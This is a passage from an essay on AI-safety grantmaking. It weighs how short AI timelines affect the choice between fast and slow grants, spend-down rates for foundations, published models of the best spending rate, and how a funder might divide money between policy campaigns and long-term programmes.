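| 38 years | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

With a median wait of 2 years, the 12-year program would have to be worth 64 times as much as the fast one. Even a program as quick as Manne's course would have only a 50% chance of producing results in time.

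A funder who doesn't know which forecasters to believe should average these probabilities, not the medians. Suppose she gives equal weight to a median wait of 2 years and one of 24. Her own median is then about five and a half years, and putting that into the formula gives the 12-year program a probability of 0.22. Averaging the two forecasts' probabilities, 0.02 and 0.71, gives a higher figure, 0.36, because the program still does well if the slower forecasters are right. A short median is therefore a weaker argument against slow grants than it seems, as long as the funder takes the longer forecasts seriously.

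The calculation also assumes that policy is worthless once transformative AI arrives. That may be right if people then lose control of AI. Otherwise, judges might still have to decide who is liable for what AI systems do, and legislators might still have to decide who benefits from them. If a policy that comes too late keeps half its value, and the median arrival time for AI is 5 years, the 12-year program needs to be worth only 1.7 times as much as the fast one. On that assumption about late policy, the required multiple can never exceed 2, however soon AI is expected.

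A pause in AI progress would also delay the date, giving slow programs time to finish. If the median forecast is 5 years and a campaign stops progress for the first five years, the 12-year program's chance of finishing in time doubles, from 0.19 to 0.38. So a funder of slow programs has a reason to support some fast ones too.

### How much a fund can spend each year

A funder who expects transformative AI soon may also want to spend down faster. Suppose a fund of *W* dollars earns a return *r* each year, and its trustees want to spend it all in equal payments at the end of each of the next *n* years. Each payment is *W·r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*, the formula banks use to set loan instalments.

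At a 5 percent return, $100 million can fund grants of about $6.5 million a year for thirty years, or $23.1 million a year for five. The five-year program gives the funder more than three times as much to spend each year before AI arrives, but its grants total only about $115 million, rather than $195 million, because the money has less time to grow.

By the same arithmetic, the roughly $10 billion in Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation would pay about $2.3 billion a year over five years. In fiscal 2025 the couple gave a little over $600 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes preparations for further growth in 2027 and 2028. That schedule is reasonable for someone who expects several more useful years, but anyone who agrees with Rodriguez would want to spend the 2028 money sooner.

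### Models of the best spending rate

Equal payments may not be the best plan. Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a simple model of a funder who has a fixed amount of capital and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Unspent money earns a return. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and if the research done by then falls short of some unknown amount, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder benefits from whatever money is left.

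The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the rate of return, the median amount of research needed, the median date of AGI, and the uncertainty about each median. With a median date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years. If it is ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade, and 1 to 2 percent after that if AGI hasn't arrived.

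The rate stays so low, even with everyone's life at stake, partly because the funder values money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier version, the funder cared only about preventing extinction and spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything that was left. Dickens changed this because he thought it made the answer too easy, but a foundation that exists to prevent a catastrophe might prefer the earlier version.

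Dickens calls his model a toy. It assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so it leaves out the lag that makes patient funding difficult. One reader objected that the field lacked people more than money. Dickens tried replacing money with labour, assuming that recruitment efforts returned 20 percent a year. With a median forecast of 2050, the model's optimal plan was recruitment alone until that year. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, but the result shows how strongly a distant date favours field-building over direct work.

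*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model that includes policy. The funder in the model controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence, which covers anything from personal connections to new laws. Within a given year, each extra dollar buys less than the one before. Old research can become irrelevant, and influence can become more expensive as competitors arrive. The funder also discounts the future because some other disaster might make the work useless.

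The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence grow. The first additions make little difference, later ones help a lot, and eventually more adds little again. The table shows the best average annual spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. Where figures differ within the article, the table gives the range.

| Difficulty of a good outcome | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
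|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer thought funders were then spending at most 3 percent. A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is close, since waiting is no use. It calls for the slowest if AGI is far away, since the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Research and influence received about equal shares of the money in every case, though spending on influence fell faster in later decades as competition pushed up its price. Election spending in 2026 suggests this competition has already begun.

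The best schedule does 39 percent better than spending a constant 4 percent a year in the medium case with a median AGI date of 2030, but less than 2 percent better in the hard case with a median of 2050. So a funder who spends too slowly achieves much less if AGI comes soon, but the exact rate hardly matters if the problem is hard and AGI is far away.

Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that they chose the model's inputs themselves and that many of them stay constant over time. They also acknowledge that the model deals poorly with research that other people pay for, which matters most when AGI is far away. Their main case assumed that the field's capital was growing by 20 percent a year. They named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed a few weeks after they published. With slower growth, the model's best spending rate is lower but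 still above funders' actual rate at the time.

The shortest timeline in each model is now longer than the shortest serious forecasts. Cook and Corlouer's shortest case had a median of 2030, which was eight years away when they wrote, and Dickens's shortest case was ten years. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in about one year. The models' longer timelines remain closer to current forecasts, since Dickens's main date of 2050 is still the expert median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

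For a donor with a one-year forecast, the best rate would probably be higher than 35 percent, but only if people could turn the money into useful work that quickly. The model's range of 5 to 35 percent applies only to money set aside for AI risk, not to a donor's whole fortune. Comparing it with the 3 percent of their wealth that Tuna and Moskovitz gave in fiscal 2025 would make their giving look slower than it is.

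Cook and Corlouer's model also allows for a "fire alarm", when the funder learns the date of AGI shortly beforehand and spends everything that remains. In one version the funder spends 10 percent of its money over the last six months, and does 36 percent better than with no alarm. The METR report, which some readers treated as such an alarm, gave no date for AGI, and informed people still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. A funder that spends everything in 2027 because of a false alarm would have nothing left for the years when the work was needed.

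### The case for fast grants

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety are working on plans that won't produce results soon enough. He puts the median date of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks that in many scenarios where the leading company doesn't solve alignment in time, only a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe.

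He therefore wants people either to press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or to seek a law or executive order in California. He would lobby Congress and the president for a pause if there were an incident about ten times as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. None of this resembles funding a professorship or a law journal. Much of it is lobbying, and charities may do only a limited amount of that.

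Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving has similar priorities, according to Rodriguez. She thinks most people should try to influence AI companies, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that pays off quickly. She also points out that someone who takes three months to change careers has only nine useful months left in a year, so waiting one more month wastes over a tenth of them. New organisations face the same problem because they have to hire people first.

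The new Congress gives fast policy work a clear target. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. So he recommends starting with measures both parties already like, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft and tightening chip export controls. He is less sure about whistleblower protection and mandatory reports of AI incidents, but thinks these might also get enough votes.

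The calculation above favored fast grants by assuming that they always succeed. A campaign for a pause within a year could easily fail. If it has a one in ten chance, the 12-year program would certainly succeed given enough time, and success would bring the same benefit either way, then the slow program is the better choice with a 5-year median. With a 2-year median, the campaign is still far better. More modest goals, such as the measures Wiblin lists, have better odds but would probably do less to prevent a catastrophe.

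### The case for keeping some slow grants

The simplest reason to keep making grants that take years to produce results is that the short forecasts may be wrong. Events departed sharply from the AI Futures Project's model within three months, and the model could also err in the other direction. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

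Preparing for longer timelines isn't always wise. Cook and Corlouer modeled when a funder who expects AGI soon should save money in case it comes late, and found that saving was only occasionally the right choice. In one such case, the chance of success was low but would rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, other dangers were unlikely to intervene, and influence either didn't get much more expensive or didn't matter much. Slow AI policy programs might meet the first condition, but influence over AI is probably getting more expensive.

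Slow grants can also make fast ones possible. A congressional office that wants an incident-reporting bill in 2027 needs someone who understands the subject, and Open Philanthropy has been paying to train such people since it launched CSET in 2019. A funder who had waited for the METR report would have found few people with that training. Some grants that look slow, such as a two-year fellowship in a Senate office, may produce results before the fellowship ends.

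The funding may also rise and fall with the forecasts. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that major safety donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, depend heavily on AI investments. He asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher.

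If AI progress stalls, slow programs will have the time they need, but their funders will be poorer. If it speeds up, donors will be richer but have less time to spend the money. A donor who wants a program to survive a stall could set aside money for it now in assets unrelated to AI, much as Olin moved into bonds before it closed. One of Chen's commenters suggests that money may be worth less to AI safety after a crash, because the danger will be less urgent. That would justify setting aside less, but slow programs would still need to pay salaries.

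### Dividing the money

According to its *Claire Zabel* profile, Coefficient Giving already has a team, led by Zabel, for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. A separate team can judge a one-year campaign against other one-year campaigns rather than against a professorship. But each team may keep getting a share of the budget just because it exists, even after the forecasts change.

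Whether a division makes sense depends partly on how much fast work is available. Rodriguez says that a lot of money is available for good projects, but many organisations can't find the right people. Her employer gets much of its funding from Coefficient Giving, though others describe the same shortage. Lawsen says in *More on Deferral* that Coefficient Giving never receives applications for much of the work he thinks most important. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, said in a report carried by the television station WFTV that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

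According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one grantmaking team has shifted towards finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them as its timelines have become shorter. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. A grant for a slow project at an established institute takes less, since someone who knows the project can renew it quickly. A funder might therefore spend most of its staff's time on fast projects while still giving much of its money to slower ones.

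The right split depends most on how likely the funder thinks the longer forecasts are. Suppose she gives a one in three chance to a median wait of 24 years and otherwise expects a median wait of 2. The 12-year program then has to be worth about four times as much as a fast one that is certain to pay off. If she gives the longer wait only a one in ten chance, the program has to be worth about twelve times as much. Few programs are that much better, so in that case she would need another reason to pay for it, such as a belief that policy will still matter after AI arrives or that the fast projects cannot use more money.
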